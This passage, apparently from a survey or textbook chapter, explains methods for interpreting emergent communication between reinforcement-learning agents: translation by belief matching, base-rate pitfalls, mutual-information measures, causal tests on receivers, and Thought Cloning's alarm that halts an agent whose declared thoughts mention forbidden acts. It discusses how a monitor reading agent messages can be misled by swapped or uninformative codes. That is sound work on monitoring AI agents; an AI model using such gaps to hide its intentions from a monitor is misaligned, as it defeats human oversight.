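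The share of steps should still be reported separately, because a monitor can use it to judge how long the message stays accurate. Someone guarding the door would see "fetch the key" on the channel for 5 steps while the worker was already heading for the door. The report should also give the highest share any single message could reach. In this window that maximum is 62.5%, so a low score may be due to the manager's schedule rather than its choice of message.

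A score of 37.5% also doesn't show whether the worker finished the job. A worker that gave up on the key after 3 steps and went to the door would get the same score as one that picked it up. The environment's record of completed events can be used to distinguish the two, so it is worth combining with labels for attempts.

A worker can also lag behind the message, for example if it needs 2 steps to finish its previous sub-task. Counting those steps against the message would be unfair. The scorer can allow for a delay but should set the limit in advance or choose it using separate episodes. If a worker alternates between the key and the door every 3 steps, a scorer who accepts a match at any delay from 0 to 3 steps will count both A and B as correct every time.

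## Reading and translating messages

The quickest way to interpret a code is to print messages beside the states in which agents sent them, look for what the states have in common, and label each symbol in English. The observer in the key room did this with A and B. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) reviewed early work on agents that learn to communicate through neural networks. They found that researchers had mostly used this kind of analysis, grouping the states that produced similar messages and trying to assign meanings by hand.

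### Labels for invented symbols

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, placed agents in a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal that specified an action (go somewhere, look somewhere or do nothing), a landmark, and the agent that should perform the action. The agent assigned the action was often a different one, which could not see the goal and so depended on messages. At every step, an agent could send one of 20 symbols or stay silent.

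Pairs of agents developed a symbol for each landmark colour and each type of action, and Mordatch and Abbeel write a typical message as "GOTO, GREEN". Larger groups also developed symbols for individual agents. If the world contained only one landmark or one type of action, no symbol for it appeared, so a reader would find no word for "go" in the messages of agents whose only action was going to landmarks.

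Mordatch and Abbeel chose the English words themselves, "purely for interpretability and visualization". They offer a video and a plot of the symbols sent in 10,000 test trials to show that the agents used the symbols consistently, but they don't count how often each label was right. Their most convincing evidence is the listeners' behaviour. On receiving GOTO, a listener set off towards the centre of all the landmarks, then turned towards one of them when the colour arrived. When two landmarks had the same colour, which had never happened in training, the listener headed for the point midway between them. This fits a symbol for a colour better than a symbol for one particular place. The symbol also couldn't have meant a direction such as "left", because each agent saw the world rotated by a random angle.

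Training also favoured a readable code. In the more complex worlds, agents earned extra reward for predicting each other's goals from the messages, and a penalty on large vocabularies discouraged synonyms. A code trained on the task reward alone might be much harder to label.

In *Emergent Communication with World Models*, Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020) used the listener's own network to label messages with pictures. The speaker saw a whole map with a forked path and a flag at the end of one branch. The listener saw only one pixel in each direction and had time to explore only one branch. It learned to predict from each message what it would see later, and its policy received that prediction as an input. The researchers could decode the prediction into an image. For one symbol, they followed the image through training. At first it showed only the general look of the map, and later the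 flag in the right-hand corridor.

This gives more information about the receiver than a label based on the sender's situation does. But the images show most of the route as well as the flag, because the listener saw both whenever it succeeded and the rest of the map never changed. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky call the meanings coarse-grained and point out that their task gives no reason to distinguish "go left" from "the flag is down the left corridor". The difference matters to a monitor, because only "go left" is an instruction to the worker.

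### Base rates and chosen examples

Readers can find meanings in messages that have none. Suppose a worker gathers wood 60% of the time, and its manager picks one of 20 messages at random. The probability that the worker gathers wood in all five of a message's sampled uses is 0.6⁵, or 0.078. If a researcher samples five uses of each message, about 1.6 of the 20 messages will show this pattern on average, and the probability that at least one does is 80%. A paper that reports only those messages will appear to have found the word for "gather wood".

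That calculation assumes that the five uses were a random sample. If the researcher instead picks the five clearest of 20 uses, almost any message will appear to refer to wood, since about 12 of the 20 will involve wood anyway. The calculation also assumes that the researcher considered only one meaning. If there are ten possible descriptions, such as "near a tree" or "facing north", each true half the time and independent of the rest, the chance that at least one fits all five uses is 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰, or 27%.

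| How the reader chooses | Random messages that seem to have a meaning |
|---|---|
| Five random uses, "gather wood" only | 7.8% |
| Five random uses, any of ten descriptions | 27% |
| Best five of 20 uses, "gather wood" only | More than 99.9% |

Matching examples are much more informative when the sub-task is rare, because how unlikely they are to occur by chance matters more than how many there are. If the worker mines iron 20% of the time, the probability that a random message coincides with mining iron in all five of its uses is only 0.0003, and a set of 20 random messages would contain 0.006 such cases on average.

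The remedy is to write down the reading and then test it on new uses drawn at random. In 50 new uses, a meaningless message would coincide with gathering wood about 30 times, so 31 matches would not support the reading, but 48 would be hard to explain by chance. The observer's dictionary in the key room does well by this standard, because fetching the key and opening the door were about equally common and the log included every episode. Software can also replace hand-picked examples. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) describes an algorithm that extracts recurring patterns from agents' messages. However, trying thousands of patterns creates the ten-descriptions problem on a larger scale, so the algorithm's findings also need to be tested on new data.

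Passing this test shows only that the message correlates with the sub-task. The receiver may still be ignoring it, as the players did in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games.

### Agents that succeed without the reader's concepts

A message can also be misread even when the receiver uses it, as with the agents that were trained on photographs and then tested on random noise. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained these agents on pairs of pictures showing different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and gave them 100 symbols for indicating the target. In one version, both agents see the same two pictures. In the other, the receiver sees a different beaver and a different bayonet, which should encourage the agents to use symbols for kinds of object.

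They then measured how similar each pair of pictures was inside the sender, inside the receiver and in the original input, which came from a network trained to recognise objects. In successful runs of the same-picture game, the correlation between the sender's similarities and the receiver's was 0.98, but each agent's correlation with the input was only 0.33. The agents' representations had moved away from categories that a person would recognise. For example, two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 inside the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

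The test on noise is harder still to square with symbols for objects:

| Trained on | Same pictures | Different pictures | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Guessing would score 50%. Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped which image was the target in pairs of noise images, and the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of pairs. If each symbol described only the target image, the two images in a pair would often get the same symbol. The result suggests that the symbols described a comparison, such as "the one with more of this feature".

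The agents may still have learned something about objects. Those trained on different pictures scored 83% when the receiver saw another beaver, so their code must have tracked something that photographs of beavers tend to share. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) offers a simple explanation for the success on noise: agents can win by computing a hash, a short code derived from low-level image content, perhaps even from individual pixels.

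*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) has since proved that the reward in such games allows pictures that share a message to have nothing in common. Suppose 100 messages are assigned at random to a huge collection of pictures, and the receiver has the full list of assignments. When it has to pick the target from two pictures, both have the same message 1% of the time, and it then guesses correctly half the time. It therefore scores 99.5%, and assigning the same message to similar pictures would not raise the score.

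The result is different if the receiver has to reconstruct the picture from the message alone. Its best guess is the average of all the pictures that share the message, and the expected error is

Σ P(m) Var[X | m],

where X is the picture and Var[X | m] measures how much the pictures sent with message m differ from each other. Grouping similar pictures now lowers the error. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal code for this task is semantically consistent, meaning that two pictures with the same message are on average more alike than two pictures chosen at random. Their proofs assume a receiver that can learn any rule. "Alike" also means close in the numerical input, so a consistent code might sort pictures by brightness and still have no word for a beaver.

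A worker choosing between two objects it can see is in much the same position as the receiver in the picture game, so a manager could use a symbol for "the brighter one" to send it to the key every time.

### Translation by matching beliefs

A translation is a reading produced by a rule, so it can be tested. The obvious rule pairs each message with the English phrase that people use most often in the same states. This brings back the base-rate problem, because the rule will pair a phrase that people use constantly with many messages.

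In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas and colleagues instead match a message to the phrase that would leave a listener with the same beliefs. If x_a is what the speaker sees and x_b what the listener sees, the beliefs that message z should produce are

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′_a) p(x′_a, x_b),

where the sum runs over everything the speaker might have seen. This is Bayes' rule applied to the speaker's habits. The mismatch between a message z and a phrase z′ is

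q(z, z′) = E[D_KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of beliefs are identical and grows as they become more different. The average gives most weight to situations in which speakers would use both z and z′. The translation of z is the phrase with the smallest q.

Suppose a listener who receives A should assign a 90% probability to the team needing the key and 10% to it needing the door. For messages from human players, the corresponding probabilities are 80% and 20% for "get the key", 50% and 50% for "hurry up", and 5% and 95% for "open the door". The divergences are 0.04, 0.37 and 2.38, so A translates as "get the key", which has the smallest. The frequency rule could have given "hurry up" if people said it all the time.

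Andreas and colleagues considered matching the listener's actions instead, but rejected it because it can produce misleading translations. In their example, one language has a name for each of three shapes, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull the lever that matches the shape's size. For a hexagon, "many" gives the listener a more accurate belief, but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever. Matching actions would therefore translate "hexagon" as "few", which would misinform anyone reading the translation about the shape.

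They also prove a limit on how much reward can be lost by matching beliefs. In a simplified one-step game with rewards between 0 and 1, a listener that acts optimally on its beliefs loses at most √(2D) if q is no more than D. For "get the key", this bound is 0.27. The bound is uninformative once D reaches 0.5, because √(2D) is then at least 1 and the listener can never lose more than 1.

**Results in the driving game.** In the hardest test by Andreas and colleagues, two cars that could not see each other had to cross a map without colliding. The researchers recorded nearly 400 games between people to learn how people use language in this task. To test the translations, they gave a listener a translated message and had it choose which of two situations the speaker had been in. A computer model of a human listener chose correctly 57% of the time with translations from the agents' code into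 English, 50% with random translations and 45% with the frequency rule. In the other direction, the agent chose correctly 61% of the time, and the alternatives again scored 50% and 45%. Agents reading their own code scored 85%.

Belief matching did better than the alternatives, but 57% is only just above chance. The model listener, which stood in for a person, agreed with real people's choices only 77% of the time in this game. Belief matching also did better than the alternatives in two simpler games, about naming colours and identifying birds.

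The researchers also had an agent drive alongside replays of human players, whose messages were translated into the agent's code. The cars completed 67% of the games with these translations and 64% with random ones, so a high completion rate alone is poor evidence that the agent understood the translations. The average reward showed a clearer benefit, at 1.54 compared with 1.35 for random translations.

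Belief matching has two limitations when the message is an instruction. First, it infers what an ideal listener should believe from how the speaker uses the code, so a message can get a confident translation even if the real worker ignores it. Second, these beliefs are about what the speaker sees. The closest English for A might be "there is a key here", which could be accurate without describing what the worker does next. The method also always returns the nearest phrase, even when nothing in English comes close, so a dictionary should print q beside every entry.

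### Testing a dictionary on the receiver

A researcher can test a guess about a symbol's meaning, such as "the last in the row", by sending the symbol to the receiver and checking what the receiver picks. Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) did this with 16 pairs of agents in *Speaking Your Language*. The sender saw five neighbouring numbers from a longer sequence, with the target number hidden. The receiver saw the whole sequence and had to pick the target from a set of candidates. Because the sender didn't know the target, it had to describe the target's position, for example as "the one after 3". Each message had three symbols from an alphabet of 26, and all the pairs learned to choose correctly more than 98% of the time.

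The researchers built their dictionary with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[p(m, c) / (p(m) p(c))] / (−log p(m, c)),

where m is a message or part of one and c is something in the sender's view. It is 0 if m and c occur together as often as chance predicts, so "gather wood" would earn no credit just for being common. They then made up new situations that the dictionary could describe, composed the messages themselves and sent them to the receiver. Guessing would score 20%.

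| Dictionary entries | Average accuracy | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Whole messages for positions such as "first" or "last" | 90% | 94% |
| Whole messages for a number in a given position | 36% | 37% |
| Separate parts for number and position | 30% | 78% |
| The same, with the position part blanked out | 22% | 28% |

Lipinski and colleagues say in their summary that the receiver achieved over 78% using parts of the dictionary. That is the best pair's score with separate parts for number and position; the average was 30%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. The entries that averaged 90% are convincing, but they cover only about 1% of the messages. They also chose the dictionary's cut-offs to maximise translation accuracy, which probably inflates all the scores a little.

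This test is still much better evidence than a table of examples, partly because it can fail. The agents succeeded 98% of the time with their own messages and far less often with most messages composed from the dictionary, so most of the code remained unexplained. Lipinski and colleagues suggest that the meaning of some parts may depend on context, as "pilot" is used with planes but not with cars.

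Their dictionary also gives a small example of why such tests matter. In the text, the symbol 7 means that the target is two places to the right of a given number, but in the printed dictionary it means that the number is two places to the right of the target. Both translations are clear English, but they are opposites, and sending 7 to the receiver would show which is correct.

### Fluent translations without paired examples

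Machine translation usually learns from sentences paired with their equivalents in another language, but nobody has such pairs for an invented code. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated agents' messages without them in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. They trained agents on a picture game with ten candidates and six-symbol messages, and collected the messages. They also collected English captions for the same set of photographs, without telling the system which caption went with which message. A language model trained on English then learned to handle both languages by repairing damaged sentences and by translating text into the other language and back until it recovered the original.

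The output reads like captions, and some of it is right. Levy and colleagues scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, using the best match among five human captions. The scores ranged from 6.1 to 9.2, depending on how similar the candidate pictures were. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. Chinese captions, translated by the same method from a smaller collection, scored 5.7, so a low score need not mean that a code has little meaning. A separate measure, CLIP, compares the text directly with the picture. The best translations scored 0.19, real captions 0.29 and translations of untrained agents' messages 0.15. The best translations were therefore less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to that of human captions.

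Some translations described the picture well and then added something that wasn't there, such as "and a mouse". Levy and colleagues attribute this to the training captions, which were all of similar length, so the system kept writing until the sentence was long enough. A reader cannot tell from the English which words came from the message and which the system added. Scoring each translation against the captions of a different picture would be a useful check. If the score hardly dropped, the system would be writing plausible captions with little help from the messages.

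A translation that matches a caption may also leave out the information the receiver used. In one version of the game, all ten pictures showed the same kind of thing, such as giraffes. The agents still found the target 71% of the time, and Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents used features like camera angle, background and size. The translations generally captured the main objects but not the fine details, yet they scored 7.4 on BLEU, higher than in the version where the pictures could show different things, such as a giraffe in one and a cow in another. When every picture shows a giraffe, "A giraffe standing in a field" could earn a good score and be useless to the receiver, because it would fit every candidate.

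For future work, Levy and colleagues suggest translating a message into English and back into the code, then using the receiver to check whether the details survived. This would catch lost information, but not every wrong translation. Suppose message A tells a worker to fetch the key and B tells it to open the door, but a system translates A as "open the door" and B as "fetch the key". If it makes the same swap on the way back, A returns as A and the worker fetches the key as usual. The system passes the test even though both English sentences are wrong. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) raises a similar puzzle about two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. To detect the swap, an English speaker has to type "fetch the key" and watch where the worker goes.

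Large language models may make fluent readings easier to produce. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes, without reporting results, showing such a model examples of agents' behaviour and the environment's states, then asking it to describe the agents' code in ordinary words. The model would describe the code using categories learned from human text, and those categories failed on Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents.

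Ma, Nguyen and Xu (2025), in *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions into a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Internal Emergent Symbolic Representation?*, tested whether versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok could translate human instructions into a hierarchical agent's internal symbols. The agent had learned to divide two simulated environments, Ant Maze and Ant Fall, into regions, which served as its symbols. The models had some success, but it depended heavily on how finely the agent had divided its environment and on how complex the task was. Newer models may do better, but they cannot use the agent's symbols to express a distinction that the agent never made. If one symbol covers the whole left half of a maze, for example, "go to the far left corner" has no exact translation.

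## Statistical links between messages, observations and actions

An observer can score a dictionary only after writing one. Researchers therefore often begin with mutual information, which needs no dictionary. It measures how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about something else, such as the action that follows:

I(m; a) = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of message m and action a, and p(a, m) is how often the pair occurs. The result is 0 if messages and actions are independent. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

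### Why information is not meaning

Suppose that the worker in the key room fetches the key in half the episodes and opens the door in the other half, and that the dictionary (A for the key, B for the door) is right 80% of the time with either message. Each matching pair then has a probability of 0.4 and each mismatched pair 0.1. If message and sub-task were independent, all four pairs would have a probability of 0.25. The information is

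2 × 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits.

A perfect match would give 1 bit of information. A dictionary that is right 80% of the time corresponds to just over a quarter of that. The observer's original log, with 95 matches in 100, gives 0.71 bits.

If the manager swaps the labels, sending B wherever it used to send A and vice versa, the same four probabilities appear in different cells. The sum is still 0.278 bits, but the dictionary is right only 20% of the time. The formula depends only on the probabilities, so any one-to-one renaming of the messages leaves the result unchanged, just as it left the reward unchanged in the signalling games.

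A high score therefore shows that some dictionary would decode the messages correctly, but not which one. However long the log is, the score cannot establish that the messages have their conventional meaning. If the manager's two messages are the English sentences "fetch the key" and "open the door", the swapped code is exactly as informative as the original, but its messages are false four times out of five. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) separately measures how well agents coordinate and how similarly they interpret the signals in a signalling game between agents in separate environments.

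### Four measures and what they miss

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Lowe and colleagues point out that it is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing, which is sensible because there is nothing to predict. The measure misses messages about what the agent saw or did earlier, or about actions more than one step ahead. It also doesn't measure any effect on the receiver. A manager that only sends messages has no action of its own, so a researcher would have to use the manager's selected subgoal instead.

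Context independence asks whether each concept has its own symbol. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, introduced it for a game on a five-by-five grid. A speaker saw a goal, such as bringing two yellow blocks to a drop-zone, and a listener had to carry it out. They estimated which symbols went with which concepts using an alignment model from machine translation. For each concept c, the measure picks the symbol that points to it most strongly and multiplies two probabilities:

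m^c = argmax p(c | m), CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(m^c | c) p(c | m^c),

where |C| is the number of concepts. A score of 1 means one symbol per concept. The measure penalises synonyms, which do a receiver no harm, and it penalises symbols whose meaning depends on the situation. In a simulation, Główka (2023), in *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints*, found that signals could be ambiguous out of context and still allow near-perfect communication. Pressure to keep the vocabulary small was enough to produce them.

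Message entropy measures how much the sender varies its message in a given situation o:

H(m | o) = −Σ p(m | o) log p(m | o).

Low entropy means that the sender is consistent, but a manager that always sends A has an entropy of 0 and conveys nothing. The information a message carries about the situation is H(m) − H(m | o), with the second term averaged over situations. A low H(m | o) therefore indicates informative messages only if the messages vary overall. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "speaker consistency" to mean something closer to a low H(m | o), the similarity of the messages that agents send for the same type of event. Agents that sent identical messages for every event would also score perfectly under that definition.

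The table shows these measures for five managers in the key room, with the sub-task counted as both the action and the concept. Key and door are again equally common, and the dictionary has no entry for C.

| Manager's habit | Information | Context independence | Entropy for a given sub-task | Dictionary is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for key, B for door, 80% of the time | 0.278 bits | 0.64 | 0.72 bits | 80% |
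| The same with A and B swapped | 0.278 bits | 0.64 | 0.72 bits | 20% |
| Always A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| A or B at random | 0 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 50% |
| A or C at random for key, B for door | 1 bit | 0.75 | 0.5 bits | 75% |

Swapping the labels changes none of the three measures. A manager that always sends A also gets half the maximum score on context independence, so a score means little without a baseline such as random or constant messages.

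### A receiver that listens and scores zero

Instantaneous coordination brings in the receiver. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it along with a version of speaker consistency scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is the mutual information between one agent's message and another agent's next action:

IC = I(m_t^k; a_{t+1}^j),

where k is the sender and j the receiver. The 0.278 bits above were a measure of this kind, since the manager sent the message and the worker performed the sub-task.

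Lowe and colleagues describe a case in which the expected value of this measure is zero although the receiver uses every message. Two players each have two actions, and the payoffs change at random every round. Player 1 always announces its next move truthfully. Player 2 sees the payoffs and the announcement and plays the best reply. The best reply to a given announcement depends on the payoffs, and over many rounds it is action 1 as often as action 2. The announcement is therefore unrelated to player 2's action when the rounds are pooled.

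Suppose that in the key room, A means "the nearer one" and B means "the farther one", and the key is nearer in half the rooms. A worker that obeys perfectly will fetch the key after half the As and half the Bs, so the mutual information between the message and the object fetched is 0 bits. Within each layout, it is 1 bit. Sorting episodes by layout works only if the log contains the same layout with different messages. If the layout alone determines the message, someone has to change the message and watch the worker, which is the idea behind Lowe and colleagues' causal influence of communication.

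Pooling data across steps can also hide occasional listening. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave agents in two apple-gathering games an extra reward for messages that changed what others did. Their coordination was high only in steps where influence was at or above its average, and influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of steps. Selecting steps by influence guarantees that the receiver was responding in them, so the high coordination score shows only that its responses were also consistent.

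Agents that were more influenced by others also received more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. These correlations came from 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, some of which may have separately increased both influence and reward.

### Messages that predicted actions and changed nothing

In the 2019 matrix-game experiments of Lowe and colleagues, which show the opposite error, messages predicted the sender's move but hardly affected the other player. In each round, both agents saw both players' payoff tables, sent one message each in random order, and then acted at the same time. Their interests overlapped only partly. The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per player, with 4, 6 or 10 possible messages, and each pair trained for 250,000 rounds.

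The agents developed no code when payoffs were fixed. Speaker consistency was at most 0.015 because they usually settled on one action and had nothing to announce. With random payoffs, speaker consistency was 0.187 in the smallest games and 0.541 in the largest, compared with 0.001 and 0.016 for random messages. The scores for random messages are above 0 because a finite log contains some chance correlation. In the smallest games, context independence was 0.408, compared with 0.137 for random messages, and message entropy was 1.116, compared with 1.386. By all three measures, the agents appeared to be communicating.

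The researchers then retrained the agents under altered conditions and measured speaker consistency again:

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Each agent receives random messages instead of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

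The entropy figures imply natural logarithms, since four equally likely messages have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.386. If speaker consistency uses the same unit, its value of 0.202 is about 0.29 bits, slightly more than in the example where the dictionary was right 80% of the time. Agents that never received each other's messages showed a link of that strength.

This happened because messages and actions shared layers. For the agent to choose actions well, training had to make situations that called for different actions easy to separate in the last shared layer. A message output with untrained, random weights that takes this layer as input then tends to produce different messages for different actions, which explains the third row. Plots of the layer showed this separation, which was absent from the last layer of a separate message network.

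In the four-action games, the value was still 0.124 with separate networks, compared with 0.008 for random messages, so the shared layers may not be the whole explanation there.

The agents did not learn to use messages that predicted their opponent's move. The payoff tables already contained the same information, so leaving out the message barely reduced the accuracy of classifiers that Lowe and colleagues trained to predict that move. Average reward in the two-action games was between 1.39 and 1.43 in all four conditions. The pattern also persisted when agents remembered the previous five rounds and trained with a different algorithm.

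Lowe and colleagues suspect the same thing could happen wherever messages and actions share layers, a common design, but they do not claim that it happens often. It is a particular concern for team members that both act and announce their next move. A manager that only sends messages has no action output of its own to create the link.

### A navigator guided by a map-reader

Messages can also matter a great deal even when the statistical evidence of their influence is weak. *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) introduces CoMON, a task in which a navigator moves through realistic 3D buildings to find coloured cylinders in a set order. The navigator sees its surroundings and knows the colour of the current goal. A second agent, the oracle, cannot move but has a map showing the goals and the navigator's position.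 The agents exchange two rounds of messages at each step. In one version, a message is two numbers that can take any value. In the other, it is two weights, one for each of two invented words.

With three goals to find, navigators without messages found 26% of them. Those that received random messages did about as well, at 28% with free numbers and 24% with word weights. Learned messages raised these figures to 63% and 70%, respectively, and a single agent with its own map also reached 70%.

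Patel and colleagues then examined what the messages conveyed. When the messages were free numbers, a simple classifier recovered the goal's colour from the navigator's first message 69.7% of the time. Guessing among the eight colours would be right 12.5% of the time if they were equally common. A classifier recovered the goal's direction, in four ranges of angle, from the oracle's second message 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

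For the word weights, they sorted the messages into three symbols and predicted in the other direction, from the situation to the symbol. Accuracy was almost 100% from the goal's colour and about 89% from its position. These figures are not comparable with the 69.7%, because the navigator used one symbol for red, white and black and another for the remaining five colours. The colour therefore determines the symbol, but guessing the colour from the symbol would be right at most 25% of the time if the colours were equally common. Patel and colleagues compare such messages to "I am looking for the red goal", which is too specific for this version.

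To check whether the navigator was listening, they counted its actions after each of the oracle's symbols:

| Usual position of the goal | Forward | Left | Right | Declares goal found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, out of view | 43.9% | 24.7% | 30.6% | 0.8% |
| Close, in front | 52.2% | 28.7% | 18.8% | 0.3% |
| Farther away, in front | 63.4% | 18.9% | 17.7% | 0.0% |

The differences are small but in a sensible direction, although the navigator declared a goal found most often after the symbol for "behind", which is surprising given the English labels. These percentages give an instantaneous coordination of only about 0.03 bits, regardless of how common each symbol was. Yet learned messages nearly tripled the share of goals found. Coordination is likely low partly because the right next step depends on walls and doorways as well as on the goal, just as the best reply depended on the payoffs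 in Lowe and colleagues' example.

Two further tests showed when the navigator stopped using the oracle's messages. Replacing the messages with random ones while the goal was in view did not change performance. When the researchers put a false goal in the building and left the oracle's map unchanged, progress fell to 29%. Patel and colleagues conclude that a navigator that can see a goal ignores the oracle and relies on its own view. The messages had the same distribution whether or not the goal was in view, so analysing them alone could not have revealed this change in the navigator's behaviour.

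### Classifiers for longer messages

Counting how often each message occurs with each action becomes impractical when a channel has billions of possible messages. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained classifiers instead. Four predators, which could not see each other, hunted four prey on a seven-by-seven grid. A capture needed at least two predators and earned 10 points, while an attempt by one predator carried a half-point penalty. Each predator broadcast a message and received a weighted sum of everyone's messages.

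To measure positive signalling, the researchers trained a classifier to predict a predator's action from the message it sent. To measure positive listening, they used another classifier to predict the action from the messages the predator received, with its own contribution removed. Both classifiers' accuracy generally rose with message size. Continuous messages gave the strongest signalling, although 32-bit strings did slightly better than continuous messages of the same length. Single symbols chosen from a list gave the weakest signalling.

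The classifier for received messages can predict a predator's action even if the predator ignores those messages. Two predators near the same prey may both move towards it because they can see it, and each one's message will then predict the other's action. Larger messages can describe more of the scene, which would raise accuracy for the same reason. A better test would compare a classifier given only the predator's own observation with one also given the messages. Even if the messages improved accuracy, that would not prove that the predator uses them.

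Li and colleagues ran one test in which they changed the messages. They plotted past observations in clusters, labelled by the message the agents had sent. A person then chose one predator's messages by finding where each new observation fell on the plot. The team did slightly worse than when the predator chose its own messages, but better than when its messages were random. This is some evidence that its teammates responded to its messages, although the person took part in only 20 episodes. The person could also succeed by matching new observations to past messages without knowing what any message meant.

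Recent work still pairs a statistical measure with a separate test of usefulness. *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) correlates messages with observations and also compares coordination with and without message exchange, using agents that learned by imitation. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures listening by the gain in reward when communication is on. It also describes a hunt in which an agent that cannot see the prey turns around one step after a teammate broadcasts that it has found it. The reward gain is stronger evidence, since a single episode could be a coincidence.

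### Thoughts declared before actions

When messages are in English, a researcher can check their conventional meaning directly. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) describes an agent with two parts. One writes a short thought at every step, such as "open red door to explore", and the other reads it and chooses the action. The two parts resemble a manager and a worker, although the agent learned by imitation rather than from reward. The training data came from a program that solves the same gridworld puzzles. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal plans into English for a million episodes and added some random noise, so apart from the noise, the thoughts in the training data described the plan behind the actions.

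Their Future Action Declaration Score is the share of actions other than movement, such as picking something up or opening a door, that the agent declared in its thoughts beforehand. They describe the scores as near-perfect, even on puzzles much harder than those in training, but show them as a colour map without exact figures. They also report no chance level, which they could get by scoring each episode's actions against thoughts from another episode.

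Unlike mutual information, this score would fall if "pick up" and "open" were swapped. But it only checks whether the agent's actions were declared in its thoughts, so it misses declarations that the agent never carries out. If an agent declares 100 pick-ups and carries out 40 of them, it scores 100% even though it never acted on 60% of its declarations. An earlier version of the agent did something similar during development. It settled on the thought "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission" at step 53 and kept it until the episode ended at step 2,880. The agent never picked up the box, so the score has no action to count.

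The score does measure how often the door opens without warning, which is the more urgent concern for someone guarding it. Hu and Clune tested an alarm of this kind by halting the agent whenever its thoughts mentioned a forbidden act. They tried three rules, which forbade touching red items, picking up balls, and picking up the object the agent had been asked to fetch. Halting the agent prevented almost all violations of each rule. The alarm would work even if the thoughts only predicted the actions without causing them. Better evidence that the thoughts affect the actions is that the agent solved nearly all the puzzles, including the hardest, when Hu and Clune replaced its thoughts with the solving program's.

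### Extracting rules automatically

When a code has no English words, software can search for statistical links between its messages and what they refer to. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (January 2026) group messages by a property of the picture that the sender saw, such as the first shape in it. Within each group, the algorithm looks for message positions that always contain the same word, and it treats positions that vary together as a combination. It then discards positions that are constant across all groups, since they don't distinguish one group from another.

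They tested it on ten senders and ten receivers playing a picture game. One set of pictures showed 100 combinations of two simple shapes and their relative position. For one version of the agents, seven of the ten words in every message never changed, and the algorithm found six rules for the other three. For example, if both shapes were filled but different, the three words were all word 10. No rule corresponded to the shapes' relative position, which suggests that these agents did not convey it and is consistent with their accuracy of only 23.5%. But more rules did not mean better communication. The most accurate version, at 36.0%, had eight rules, while another with ten rules reached only 27.4%.

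The second set contained photographs of people, animals and round objects, with 96 attributes such as colours and activities. Receivers chose correctly about 95% of the time, and the algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. In at least one sender's code, each rule linked a combination of words to a single value such as "skateboarding". Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may struggle with such codes, in which a whole message stands for one concept.

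Requiring a word to be constant is a stricter test than mutual information. For the shape pictures, the researchers first dropped any message that made up less than 15% of a sender's messages for a combination. Applying the same filter to the observer's original log in the key room would give the rule "key: A", because B accompanied only 3 of the 51 key episodes. The code that matches 80% of the time carries 0.278 bits but would give no rule, because B's 20% share is above the 15% cutoff.

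*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) addresses the related task of finding the smallest pieces of a message that correspond to a meaning. The paper notes that its method uses only a corpus of messages and their meanings, with no access to the agents, so the pairings it finds cannot show whether a receiver acts on the messages.

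## Compositional structure in messages

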